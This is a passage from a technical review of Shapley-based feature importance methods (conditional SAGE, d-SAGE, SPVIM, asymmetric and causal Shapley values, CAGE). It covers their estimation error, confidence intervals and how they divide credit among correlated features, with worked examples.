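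Direct tests of conditional SAGE are rare. Burk and colleagues compared marginal and conditional SAGE across software packages, using a Gaussian sampler for the conditional version. In one simulation, the outcome was $2x_1+x_3$ plus noise, and $x_1$ had a correlation of up to 0.75 with $x_2$, a feature that was not used to generate the outcome. The packages xplainfi and fippy agreed closely on both versions. On bicycle rental data, they agreed on marginal SAGE but gave different conditional values for some features. Burk and colleagues had converted categories, such as the year and whether it was a working day, to numbers. A normal distribution describes such numbers badly, so small differences between the two Gaussian samplers affected the results. These tests show whether packages agree, but packages can agree on incorrect values.

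### Skipping calculations with known independencies

Knowledge of the dependence can also save work. Suppose the outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ is merely correlated with $x_1$. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ carries no further information about the outcome, so its contribution after $x_1$ must be zero if the model is the best possible one. Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, prove this for squared error and cross-entropy loss. Their method, d-SAGE, works as follows:

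1. Learn a graph from the data whose arrows connect directly dependent variables, including the outcome.
2. Draw feature orderings as in ordinary SAGE.
3. Before adding a feature, check in the graph whether it is independent of the outcome given the features already known. The check, called d-separation, takes little time.
4. If it is, record a contribution of zero. Otherwise, estimate the contribution by conditional sampling.

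The arrows in the learned graph need not show true causes, because d-SAGE only uses the independencies. In simulations with 10 to 100 variables and 10,000 rows, learning the graph took at most 40 seconds and produced almost no false independencies. d-SAGE reduced the running time of SAGE roughly in proportion to the share of contributions it could skip. The largest SAGE values typically changed by less than 1% for linear models and by slightly more for random forests.

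Luther and colleagues also studied a logistic regression that predicted nicotine use from twelve features of 1,885 people. Five runs of ordinary SAGE took over 12 hours. Computing the graph took 0.035 seconds, and it identified 38% of the contributions as unnecessary. Setting these to zero barely changed most values but cut the importance of education by about a third, so either the graph or the model was imperfect.

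The requirement that the model be optimal matters most when someone uses SAGE to look for faults. In the earlier model $2x_1+x_2$, where $x_2$ is independent of both $x_1$ and the outcome, the true SAGE value of $x_2$ is −1. With a correct graph, d-SAGE skips every contribution of $x_2$ and gives it a value of 0, which hides the error that SAGE would reveal. The values then add up to 4, although the model reduces the loss by only 3.

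### Wrong assumptions and too little data

In *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) divide the error of an estimated conditional value into two parts. Structural bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because the method's assumptions are wrong. Observation bias is the additional error from using a finite sample. Reducing one often increases the other.

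The trade-off is easy to calculate for the method based on nearby rows. For the model $2x_1$ and a correlation of 0.8 between the features, the true conditional value at $x_2=1$ is 1.6. With weights of width $\sigma$, the estimate is centred on $1.6/(1+\sigma^2)$, which falls further below the true value as $\sigma$ grows.

| Width $\sigma$ | Centre of the estimates | Typical random error, 100 rows | Typical random error, 10,000 rows |
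|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With 100 rows, a width of 0.5 is slightly better overall than 0.1, despite its larger structural bias, but with 10,000 rows, 0.1 is far better. As the width grows without limit, the weights of the rows become equal and the result approaches the marginal value.

Olsen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations. With only 100 training rows, assuming independence became more accurate relative to the other methods, and with 5,000 or 20,000 rows it fell further behind.

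Flexible estimators can fail locally even with plenty of data. Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise to a bicycle rental dataset and a census income dataset. Its values were near 0 in 99.9% of rows and near 10 in the rest, about 15 rows of the bicycle data and 33 of the census data. A surrogate trained on all the rows gave the noise high importance for cases with values near 10. A good average score would not reveal this error because such cases are so rare.

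They also gave the census data two columns for working time, one in hours per week and one in minutes. The columns carry the same information, so their conditional values should be equal. The marginal version credited only the hours column. The surrogate credited both, but unequally, so it had learned only part of the dependence. Analysts can run both checks on their own data without knowing any true Shapley values, by adding a noise column and a copy of a feature in other units.

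### Choosing a method

For continuous features that look roughly normal, the Gaussian method is accurate and needs almost no preparation, and a copula extends it to skewed features. For a few binary features and thousands of rows, matching rows exactly is enough. Datasets with both numerical and categorical features need conditional inference trees, an adversarial random forest, an autoencoder or a regression that accepts categories. Converting categories to numbers so that a Gaussian sampler will run is risky, as the bicycle data showed.

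The choice of method also depends on the model being explained. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend a regression similar in form to the model, which means trees for a tree ensemble and a smooth regression for a smooth model. They also find that generative samplers, such as trees and autoencoders, are good and stable options. A sampler makes sense for comparing several models on the same data, and a regression for explaining many predictions of one model.

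Fitting a separate regression or tree for every coalition is practical up to about ten features. With 14 features there are 16,382 coalitions, and some of the separate regressions above took days or weeks. With more features, an autoencoder or a surrogate trained on random coalitions avoids fitting a model for each one. Frye and colleagues used both on images with hundreds of pixels. Another option is to calculate only a sample of coalitions. The R package described in *shapr* (2025), which also has a Python wrapper, does this for local values and monitors whether the estimates have converged.

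With a few hundred rows or fewer, a simple method with a slightly wrong assumption may beat a flexible one, and the marginal estimate is worth including as a baseline. With thousands of rows, a flexible method has enough data to learn the dependence in common cases, though not necessarily in rare ones. At either size, the most direct way to choose between methods is to compare their squared-error scores on held-out rows. If none clearly beats the marginal estimate, either the dependence hardly affects the model's average outputs or the methods have failed to learn it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

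## How certain is an estimated global importance?

An estimated importance can be wrong for four reasons, and more computing time helps with only the first:

- Orderings and fill-ins: software tries only a random sample of feature orderings, and of values for the withheld features.
- Test cases: the estimate is an average over a limited number of cases, not over the whole population.
- The trained model: a different training set or algorithm would have produced a different model. This matters for the importance of a learner or of the data-generating process, but not for describing one fixed model.
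- The estimated dependence: the conditional version needs a sampler or a regression, which may be inaccurate.

These errors can differ greatly in size. For the model $2x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the conditional SAGE value of $x_1$, measured against the model's own output, is 2.72. If we have 500 test cases, know the conditional distribution exactly, and run 100,000 passes of the SAGE algorithm, the standard error from the random passes is about 0.014, while the standard error from having only 500 cases is about 0.15.

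The choice of model can matter even more. Williamson and Feng predicted deaths in intensive care with both boosted trees and neural networks, and the two models' rankings of features by mean absolute SHAP had a rank correlation of only 0.37. The correlation was 0.71 for rankings by SPVIM, which describes the population.

### What the original SAGE intervals measure

Each pass of the SAGE algorithm gives every feature one credit, and the estimate is the average credit. Covert and colleagues use the spread of the credits across passes, $\sigma_i$, to form a 95% interval of

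$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of passes, not the number of cases. All the passes draw from the same dataset, so running the algorithm for longer makes the interval as narrow as one likes. In the example its half-width would be about 0.03, but an interval for the population value needs a half-width of about 0.29.

The original interval is right for deciding when to stop the algorithm, which is one of the uses Covert and colleagues propose, but it is easy to misread on a chart. Their chart of genes that help to predict breast cancer subtypes has error bars labelled as 95% confidence intervals. The test set had 111 patients, and the bars don't show how much the values might change with a different 111 patients.

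Burk and colleagues use the same variances in xplainfi to stop the calculation early, but they don't offer the intervals as statistical inference because their coverage is unclear. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, and it should be 0.95 for a 95% interval. They argue that there are too few established methods and coverage studies, and that a package shouldn't expose users to unvalidated methods.

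For a fixed model, the uncertainty from the test cases is fairly easy to include. One can compute the local Shapley values of the loss and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of cases. The Python package fippy offers simple intervals of this kind, based on the losses of individual test cases.

To include the uncertainty from training, xplainfi can train the model repeatedly on random parts of the data. These parts overlap, so the results vary less than they would across fresh datasets, and an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio widens it. With ten splits of two thirds training data and one third test data, the correction makes the standard error about 2.4 times as large. Burk and colleagues allow it for all their measures but call it experimental for all except permutation importance.

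A learner's interval for a feature's importance can exclude zero even when the feature has no effect on the outcome. In one example, the outcome was $2x_1+x_3$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The corrected interval for the permutation importance of $x_2$ ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017 on the scale of $R^2$. This result is sensible for the learner if the boosted trees it produces make slight use of $x_2$, but concluding that $x_2$ affects the outcome would be a mistake.

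### Inference for SPVIM

Williamson and Feng give intervals for the population. They score the model for each sampled subset of features on cases it has not seen. With $n$ cases and $m$ sampled subsets, the variance of an estimate is approximately

$$\frac{A}{n} + \frac{B}{m}$$

where $A$ reflects the variation between cases and $B$ the variation between subsets. The interval therefore includes both.

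There is no separate term for errors in the trained models, because SPVIM uses the best possible model for each subset. That model maximizes predictive power, so a small departure from it hardly reduces predictive power. With squared loss, predictions that miss the best ones by 0.1 raise the expected loss by only 0.01. If the model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than the sampling error, which shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, so the effect of imperfect training becomes negligible in large samples.

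The original paper contradicts Gnasso's description of this inference as closely tied to the marginal version. SPVIM uses the best model for each subset of features, which makes full use of the dependence between features, and it never fills in withheld features. In Williamson and Feng's simulation, one feature had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.7 with a feature that did. Its true SPVIM is about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the feature that had the effect. A marginal measure of the true regression function would be zero for the feature with no effect.

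That simulation had 200 features and between 500 and 4,000 cases, with 1,000 random datasets of each size. Coverage rose to the intended 95% as the number of cases grew, even though the models were boosted trees, which aren't guaranteed to improve as fast as the theory requires. That requirement may therefore be stricter than necessary. The intervals can still be too wide to support many conclusions. Williamson and Feng call theirs "quite wide" for the intensive care data, which had 4,000 records.

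### Why plugging in a fitted model is biased

Whitehouse and colleagues study the marginal versions of mean squared and mean absolute SHAP for the unknown function $E[Y\mid X=x]$. The obvious way to estimate mean squared SHAP is to train a model, compute its local Shapley values and average their squares. Small errors in the model affect this estimate much more than they affect an estimate of predictive power, because the best model maximises predictive power but not mean squared SHAP.

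Suppose the outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise and the features are independent and standard normal. A regression that penalises large coefficients returns $1.9x_1$. The true mean squared SHAP of $x_1$ is 4, but the plug-in estimate is $1.9^2 = 3.61$. With 10,000 cases, an interval that accounts only for which cases were sampled would run from about 3.51 to 3.71 and miss the true value. More cases would narrow the interval, but it would still miss the true value unless the model also improved fast enough.

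The corrected estimate uses pairs of cases, $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$. For each pair it computes

$$\phi(X)^2 + 2\phi(X)\left[\psi(X,X')-\phi(X)\right] + \alpha(X')\left[Y'-\mu(X')\right]$$

and then averages over all pairs. Here $\mu$ is the fitted model, $\phi$ is the estimated local Shapley value, and $\psi(X,X')$ is the local Shapley value at $X$ with $X'$ as the only background row. The second term corrects errors in $\phi$ as a description of the fitted model. The third corrects errors in the model itself by comparing its predictions with real outcomes. The weight $\alpha$ measures how strongly a change in the prediction at a point would change the mean squared SHAP.

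In the example, $\phi$ is exactly right for the fitted model, so the second term averages to zero. With independent features, the estimated weight is $2\phi = 3.8x_1$. The prediction error is $0.1x_1$ plus noise, so the third term averages to $3.8\times0.1 = 0.38$. The corrected estimate is 3.99, and the remaining error of 0.01 is the square of the error in the coefficient. As with SPVIM, the model's error then only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, provided the estimates of the other quantities are also good enough. All of these estimates must come from separate data.

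Someone who wants to explain the fitted model $1.9x_1$ doesn't need the third term, because 3.61 is the right answer for that model.

### Why the absolute value needs smoothing

The factor $2\phi$ in the second term is the slope of the squaring function. The slope of the absolute value is −1 below zero and +1 above it, so a tiny error in a local value near zero can reverse the correction. Such values are common, since a feature may be irrelevant to many people. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|u|$ with

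$$|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$$

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1. At zero the two expressions are equal, and far from zero they are nearly so. With $\beta = 10$, a local value of 0.5 counts as almost exactly 0.5, while a value of 0.05 counts as 0.023.

The smoothing adds bias, so $\beta$ has to increase with the number of cases. But a larger $\beta$ makes the curve bend more sharply at zero, which magnifies errors in the estimated local values. If the density of the local values is bounded near zero, the error of the estimates has to shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$. A reliable interval therefore requires a better model for mean absolute SHAP, the more popular summary, than for mean squared SHAP.

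### Dependence returns in the marginal version

The marginal version evaluates the model at spliced points, but outcomes exist only for real cases. To correct the model's errors at spliced points, Whitehouse and colleagues have to give more weight to real cases that resemble them. When features are dependent, $\alpha$ therefore contains the ratio

$$\omega_S(x) = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)}$$

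which compares how common a point is among splices with how common it is in the real data. With a correlation of 0.8 between two standard normal features, the ratio is 0.4 at (1, 1), 33 at (1, −1) and about 4,900 at (1.5, −1.5). A handful of unusual cases can dominate the correction.

The method thus works only if real data cover the spliced points well enough. The October 2026 version of the paper states this as a condition that $E[\omega_S^q]$ is finite for some $q$ greater than 2, and calls it mild. It is less mild than it sounds. For two standard normal features with correlation $r$, the ratio is

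$$\omega(x) = \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\exp\left(\frac{r^2x_1^2-2rx_1x_2+r^2x_2^2}{2(1-r^2)}\right)$$

To find $E[\omega^q]$, raise this to the power $q$, multiply by the joint density of the features and integrate. The exponent of the product is $-\tfrac12$ times a quadratic expression. Along the line $x_1=x_2$ its coefficient is $(1+qr)/(1+r)$, and along $x_1=-x_2$ it is $(1-qr)/(1-r)$. The integral is finite only if both are positive, which means $|r|<1/q$. It then equals

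$$E[\omega^q] = \frac{(1-r^2)^{q/2}}{\sqrt{1-q^2r^2}}$$

Since $q$ must exceed 2, the condition holds only for correlations below 0.5 in absolute value. Whitehouse and colleagues do not work out this case. The condition is sufficient for their theorem but may not be necessary, so at a correlation of 0.6 an interval could still be correct, though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

With more features, the limit applies to every way of dividing them into known and withheld features. Suppose a normally distributed feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of three others, which are independent of one another. Every pair is below the limit, but the feature has a correlation of 0.69 with the sum of the other three, so the condition fails.

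Exact relationships between features are also excluded. If one column is a copy of another, some splices can never occur in real data, and weighting cannot make up for the missing cases. To learn the local Shapley values, Whitehouse and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the ratio stays between two positive constants, which no pair of correlated normal features satisfies.

### Intervals for conditional SAGE

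Gnasso constructs intervals for conditional SAGE with squared loss and the model's own output as the outcome. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the cases into three parts.
2. For each part, fit a copula to the other two, to supply the conditional draws.
3. For each case in the part, follow 30 random orderings, with 20 draws of the withheld features for each coalition.
4. Average the feature's contributions over the orderings to get one value per case.
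5. Average these values over all cases, and divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error.

Fitting the copula to other cases, known as cross-fitting, prevents a case from influencing the distribution used to explain it.

Using only 20 draws would normally cause a bias, because squared loss counts the noise in their average as error. For $2x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, the noise raises the SAGE value of $x_1$ from 2.72 to about 2.86. That is almost one standard error with 500 cases, and nearly two with 2,000. Gnasso avoids the bias by splitting the draws into two independent batches of ten, with average predictions $\hat v^{(a)}$ and $\hat v^{(b)}$, and replacing the squared error with

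$$\left(f(x)-\hat v^{(a)}\right)\left(f(x)-\hat v^{(b)}\right)$$

The noise in one batch is independent of the noise in the other, so on average the product equals the true squared error.

Gnasso tested the intervals on simulated data with five features and 500 cases. Except in the last row below, the features were normally distributed and the model was $2x_1+x_2+x_3$.

| Dependence between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Coverage for $x_1$ | Coverage for $x_2$ |
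|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Correlation 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Correlation 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Wrong type of copula | 0.80 | 0.88 |

When all the features were independent, coverage was between 0.91 and 0.96 across the five. Each correlated result comes from 60 runs, so a method with a true coverage of 0.95 would usually have a measured coverage of at least 0.89. The 0.90 could be due to chance, but the 0.78 is very unlikely to be.

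In the last row, low values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ occurred together more often than a normal copula allows, but the method fitted a normal copula. The estimate for $x_1$ was too low by about 0.11 on average, and the estimate for $x_2$ was too high by 0.09. More data would not fix this, since the intervals would shrink around the wrong values. Gnasso proves a limit on the size of this bias, but the limit depends on how far the fitted copula is from the true one, which nobody knows with real data.

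These intervals are best read as describing a fitted model. The theorem also allows the model to be an estimate of an unknown function, but the procedure lacks the correction that Whitehouse and colleagues make using real outcomes. If the fitted model is $1.9x_1$ and the true function is $2x_1$, the values add up to 3.61 instead of 4.

### Why coverage fails near collinearity

At a correlation of 0.9, more data made coverage worse because the estimated standard error for $x_1$ fell, as expected, but the actual spread of the estimates across runs hardly changed.

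| Cases | Estimated standard error | Actual spread | Coverage for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when features are nearly collinear, meaning that one almost determines the other. This explanation is hard to believe for normally distributed features, because 2,000 cases are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.9 to within about 0.005.

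The random orderings offer a simpler explanation. In this model, $x_1$ contributes 8.41 on average if it joins before $x_2$, but only 0.76 if it joins after. The formula in the paper doesn't say that each case gets its own orderings. If all the cases in a part share the same 30, there are only 90 orderings in total, however many cases there are. Chance differences in how often $x_1$ comes first then give the estimate a standard error of

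$$\frac{(8.41-0.76)/2}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.40$$

The estimated standard error omits this variation because shared orderings shift all the cases in a part together. Combining the 0.40 with the estimated standard errors gives predicted spreads of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual ones. Confirming that the cases share orderings would require inspecting the program.

Gnasso reports that using more than 30 orderings made no material difference, but tested this only with independent features. In a linear model with independent features, each feature contributes the same amount on average wherever it comes in the ordering. Gnasso also notes that there should be at least about as many orderings as cases for the error to be negligible. Williamson and Feng avoid this requirement by including the variation between sampled subsets in their variance.

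If this explanation is right, drawing new orderings for each case would largely solve the problem. Gnasso recommends either estimating the variance with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, or reporting a single importance for the whole group of correlated features. The bootstrap would help only if each repetition also drew new orderings.

### Tests of zero importance

Whether a test finds that a feature's importance differs from zero can depend on whether the importance is conditional or marginal. In the simulation from an earlier section where $x_2$ is unused but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, Gnasso's conditional interval for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 runs. The marginal interval excluded zero in 5% of runs, as expected by chance when the true value is zero. Both results were correct, because the true conditional value for $x_2$ is 1.28, even though the model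 doesn't use it. A significant conditional value therefore isn't evidence that the model uses a feature. The conditional intervals covered the true values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in only 77% and 70% of runs, but the true value for $x_2$ is far enough from zero that its intervals still excluded zero.

Uncertainty is also harder to estimate when a feature's importance is exactly zero. In SPVIM, adding a useless feature leaves the best model unchanged, so the losses with and without it cancel in every case. The variation between cases then contributes nothing to the variance, and the usual test gives too many false positives as the number of sampled subsets grows. Williamson and Feng solve this by using separate parts of the data to estimate the two quantities they compare, so the errors no longer cancel. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which makes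 some intervals wider than necessary. Gnasso makes no adjustment, and the test flagged a feature with zero importance in 5% of 80 simulated runs. That feature's interval had some width only because the fill-ins were random.

Testing many features adds false positives. With 20 useless features and a 5% threshold, an average of one will look important by chance. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the chance of any false positive when confirming a hypothesis, and limiting the share of findings that are false positives in exploratory work. Gnasso applied the stricter kind of correction to a model of concrete strength, and all eight features remained significant. Their order was less certain because some intervals overlapped, with fine aggregate at about 8 to 16, slag at 7 to 13 and coarse aggregate at 5 to 11.

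Choosing the most important features and then testing them on the same data creates a further bias, because some of them ranked highly by chance. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) corrects for this by calculating how surprising a result would be among only the datasets that would have led to the same selection.

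## How should credit be divided between features that carry the same information?

Even when we know exactly how features depend on each other, we still have to choose how to divide credit between them. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the day's temperature and ignores the season, which largely determines the temperature. Conditional Shapley values average over all orderings of the features, so the season and the temperature each get half the credit for what they both explain. That shared credit could instead go to the season because it is the cause, to the temperature because the model uses it, or to the two as a group.

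Unless stated otherwise, the global values below are SAGE values measured against the model's own output, as in earlier sections.

### What copies do to a share

Suppose a model is $3x_1 + 2x_2$ with independent standard normal features, and we add columns that repeat $x_1$, such as the same income in another currency. In the conditional version, the first copy to join gets all 9 units and the others add nothing.

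| Columns containing $x_1$ | Share of each | Combined share | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| two | 4.5 | 9 | 4 |
| three | 3 | 9 | 4 |

With three copies, $x_2$ ranks first, although neither the model nor the information in the data has changed. In the marginal version, copies that the model doesn't use get zero and $x_1$ keeps its 9. But if retraining the model puts a coefficient of 1 on each of the three copies, the marginal shares are also 3 each.

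Adding up the copies' shares works here only because the model has no interactions. In the model $x_1x_2$, each feature gets 1/2 of the variance. If we add a copy of $x_1$, the credit in each ordering goes to whichever feature completes a pair of $x_2$ and either copy. $x_2$ does this in two thirds of the orderings, so its share rises to 2/3 and the two copies' combined share falls to 1/3. Copying can also raise a combined share, as in an earlier example where copying an unused feature raised its share from 32% to 43% of the variance.

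### One player for the whole group

Grouping avoids this by treating correlated features as a single player, so that they join a coalition together. In both models above, the group containing $x_1$ then gets the same share however many copies of $x_1$ it contains. Putting thirty features into five groups also makes the calculation much shorter, because it reduces the number of coalitions from about a billion to 32.

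However, a group's share gives no information about its individual members. For the model $2x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, the group of both features gets all 4 units, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores $x_2$. The analyst also has to decide which features belong in a group, which is easy for copies but much harder for features with a correlation of 0.6.

### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the individual features but change the weights of the orderings:

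$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\right]$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ of the feature orderings $\pi$ add up to one, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, one gives zero weight to every ordering in which a known effect comes before its cause, and equal weight to the rest. Efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom still hold, but symmetry does not.

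In the model $2x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, let $x_1$ be the temperature and $x_2$ the season, on a scale of how warm it usually is. The season affects the temperature, so the only permitted ordering puts the season first. The season gets the 2.56 units it explains alone, and the temperature gets the remaining 1.44. The ordinary conditional values are 1.28 for the season and 2.72 for the temperature. If $x_2$ were instead an effect of temperature, such as ice cream sales, the temperature would come first and get all 4 units.

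Frye and colleagues explained a neural network trained on the census income data from earlier sections. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, in every ordering, which leaves one ordering in 495. Sex had a fairly small ordinary conditional value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which then get credit only for what they add. Sex could therefore have a large asymmetric value even if the network didn't use the sex column.

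The opposite ordering is useful for some questions about fairness. Suppose women apply more often to a university department that rejects most applicants, and we consider the choice of department a legitimate reason for different admission rates. If department comes before gender in the ordering, gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

### Genes and tumour stage

In a recent medical application, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied how much gene activity contributes to predicting relapse in colorectal cancer, given that gene activity may act partly through the tumour's stage. They had data on 845 patients, 676 for training and 169 for testing, and used a random forest adapted to a mix of many genes and a few clinical features. They treated the activity levels of 500 genes as a single player.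 They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The permitted orderings can be converted into weights for coalitions, which leaves less to evaluate because there are far fewer coalitions than orderings. With genes G, stage D and another feature C, and the rule that G precedes D, the permitted orderings are GDC, GCD and CGD. D joins after G alone in one of the three and after both G and C in the other two, so in calculating D's credit, the coalition {G} gets a weight of 1/3 and {G, C} gets 2/3.

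| Feature | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Gender, age and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Retraining without the genes lowered the C-index only from 0.754 to 0.731. The genes' conditional value is much larger because it also credits them with information that other features share. The further rise to 0.173 comes from the ordering rule, so it isn't evidence for that rule. Gene activity in a tumour, unlike an inherited gene, can change as the disease advances, so the assumed direction may be partly wrong. The genes' total also includes a feature built by predicting the stage from gene activity. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the values as causal effects without further assumptions.

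### Does the ordering matter in the marginal version?

They also consider asymmetry a poor match for the marginal version, since it makes little sense to model the direction of a dependence while ignoring the dependence itself. In the marginal version, the distribution of the withheld features doesn't depend on the values of the known ones. The ordering therefore makes no difference to local values if the model is a sum $g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_d(x_d)$, because feature $i$ adds $g_i(x_i)-E[g_i(X_i)]$ regardless of when it is added.

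It is false if features interact. Let $f = x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and both have mean 1. The average prediction is 1, and the prediction at (2, 3) is 6. Knowing only $x_1$ gives an expected prediction of $2\times1=2$, and knowing only $x_2$ gives $1\times3=3$.

| Ordering | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 1 | 4 |
| $x_2$ first | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

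For any means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, $x_1$ adds more when it joins second by

$$(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)$$

so the ordering generally matters whether or not the features are independent.

For marginal SAGE, the order in which features are added can matter even in a linear model. If the model is $x_1+x_2$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the first feature added reduces the loss by 2.6 and the second by 1. This is because marginal SAGE computes predictions as if the features were independent, but measures the loss against outcomes that reflect their correlation.

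A drawback of this sensitivity is that an ordering rule can change the explanation even when the features are independent. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, with all combinations equally likely. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If we declare $x_1$ a cause of $x_2$, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1/2, even though the supposed effect has zero strength.

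### Intervening on the real features

Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead:

$$v(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

This definition resembles that of Janzing and colleagues, but they intervene only on the model's inputs. Here the intervention is on the features in the world, so setting the season also changes the temperature, but not vice versa.

A feature's contribution then has two parts. The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when the feature is set to its known value and the distribution of the withheld features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result. In the model $2x_1$, at the point (1, 1), setting the season first has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1.6. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so the predictions for two days at 13 degrees get the same explanation,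 although 13 degrees is warm for winter and may be cool for autumn.

The table gives the shares of $(x_1, x_2)$ for the same model and the same correlation of 0.8 under four explanations of the correlation. The marginal shares are (4, 0) in every row.

| Why the features are correlated | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (2.72, 1.28) | (1.44, 2.56) | (2.72, 1.28) |
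| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (2.72, 1.28) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| A hidden feature causes both | (2.72, 1.28) | (2.72, 1.28) | (4, 0) |
| Each influences the other | (2.72, 1.28) | (2.72, 1.28) | (2.72, 1.28) |

Causal Shapley values distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, which an ordering can't do. They still average over both orderings, so in the top row a root cause shares its indirect effect with the feature it acts through. Combining the two methods gives the root cause all of that effect. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological theories that support each choice and say the choice should depend on the context.

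### CAGE

The causal column also follows *CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), a global method that uses this kind of intervention in the SAGE algorithm. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. The algorithm goes through the groups in that order and draws values for the withheld features given their causes. It also takes a group's known features into account if the features in that group influence each other, but not if they have a hidden common cause.

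When features depend on each other only through a hidden common cause, CAGE gives the same values as marginal SAGE, including negative ones. For $x_1-2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8 between the two features, the shares are again −0.6 and 2.4.

Breuer and colleagues tested CAGE on simulated data with known causes. In one dataset, two features completely determined a third, which had the largest coefficient in the formula for the outcome. With a linear regression, SAGE ranked the third feature first, while CAGE ranked it last. CAGE's definition doesn't guarantee such a low ranking. If $x_2 = x_1+x_3$, with $x_1$ and $x_3$ independent and standard normal, and the model returns $x_2$, then $x_2$ gets a causal share of 1 and each of its causes gets 1/2. Only an ordering rule would reduce the share of $x_2$ to zero. The SAGE values followed the coefficients, as marginal values tend to, so the experiment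 doesn't show how CAGE differs from conditional SAGE.

Breuer and colleagues used records of 1,500 people to explain two models that predicted Alzheimer's disease from seven features. Their causal order put age, sex, education and a genetic risk factor first, then amyloid beta, then two other biological markers. The results were close to those of SAGE. The last two markers lost some importance, but the root causes did not gain it. There was no known right answer to compare with, and they acknowledge that the unclear causal structure made the results ambiguous.

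### When nobody knows the graph

The usual objection to these methods is that people rarely know the causal graph, but asymmetric values need only a partial ordering of the features. Causal values also require the user to specify which groups of features have hidden common causes, and the software package *shapr* takes these inputs. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric values partly because clinical researchers often lack the additional information.

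A wrong graph can make the shares badly wrong without any warning. All four rows of the table describe the same joint distribution, so more data on these two features can't show which row is right. An analyst who believes that $x_2$ causes $x_1$ gives $x_2$ an asymmetric share of 2.56, but if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, that share should be 0. This is less of a problem for d-SAGE, whose arrows need not show true causes. Where several graphs are plausible, it seems wise to calculate the shares under each and report how far they differ.

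Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, learn the graph from the data:

1. Connect all the features, then remove the link between any two that statistical tests find independent given some of the others.
2. Work out the direction of as many links as possible, and estimate the strength of each effect.
3. Fill in withheld features by linear regression on their causes.
4. Multiply each feature's value by its share of the estimated causal effects on the real outcome, then rescale the values so that they add up to the usual total.

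The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Step 4 also changes what the values describe. In a simulation, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of 0, and KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. Ng and colleagues treat the 1.95 as an error, but a marginal value is zero for a feature the model doesn't use, so the trained model evidently did respond to coffee. Causal SHAP's 0 therefore correctly describes coffee's effect on lung cancer risk but not its effect on the model's output.

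Causal SHAP was also tested on two medical datasets by adding features from most to least important and measuring how well a random forest separated patients with the disease from those without it. It scored 0.8594 on one dataset and 0.6271 on the other, against 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best alternatives. The scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these small leads are little evidence that Causal SHAP ranks features better.

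### Columns calculated from other columns

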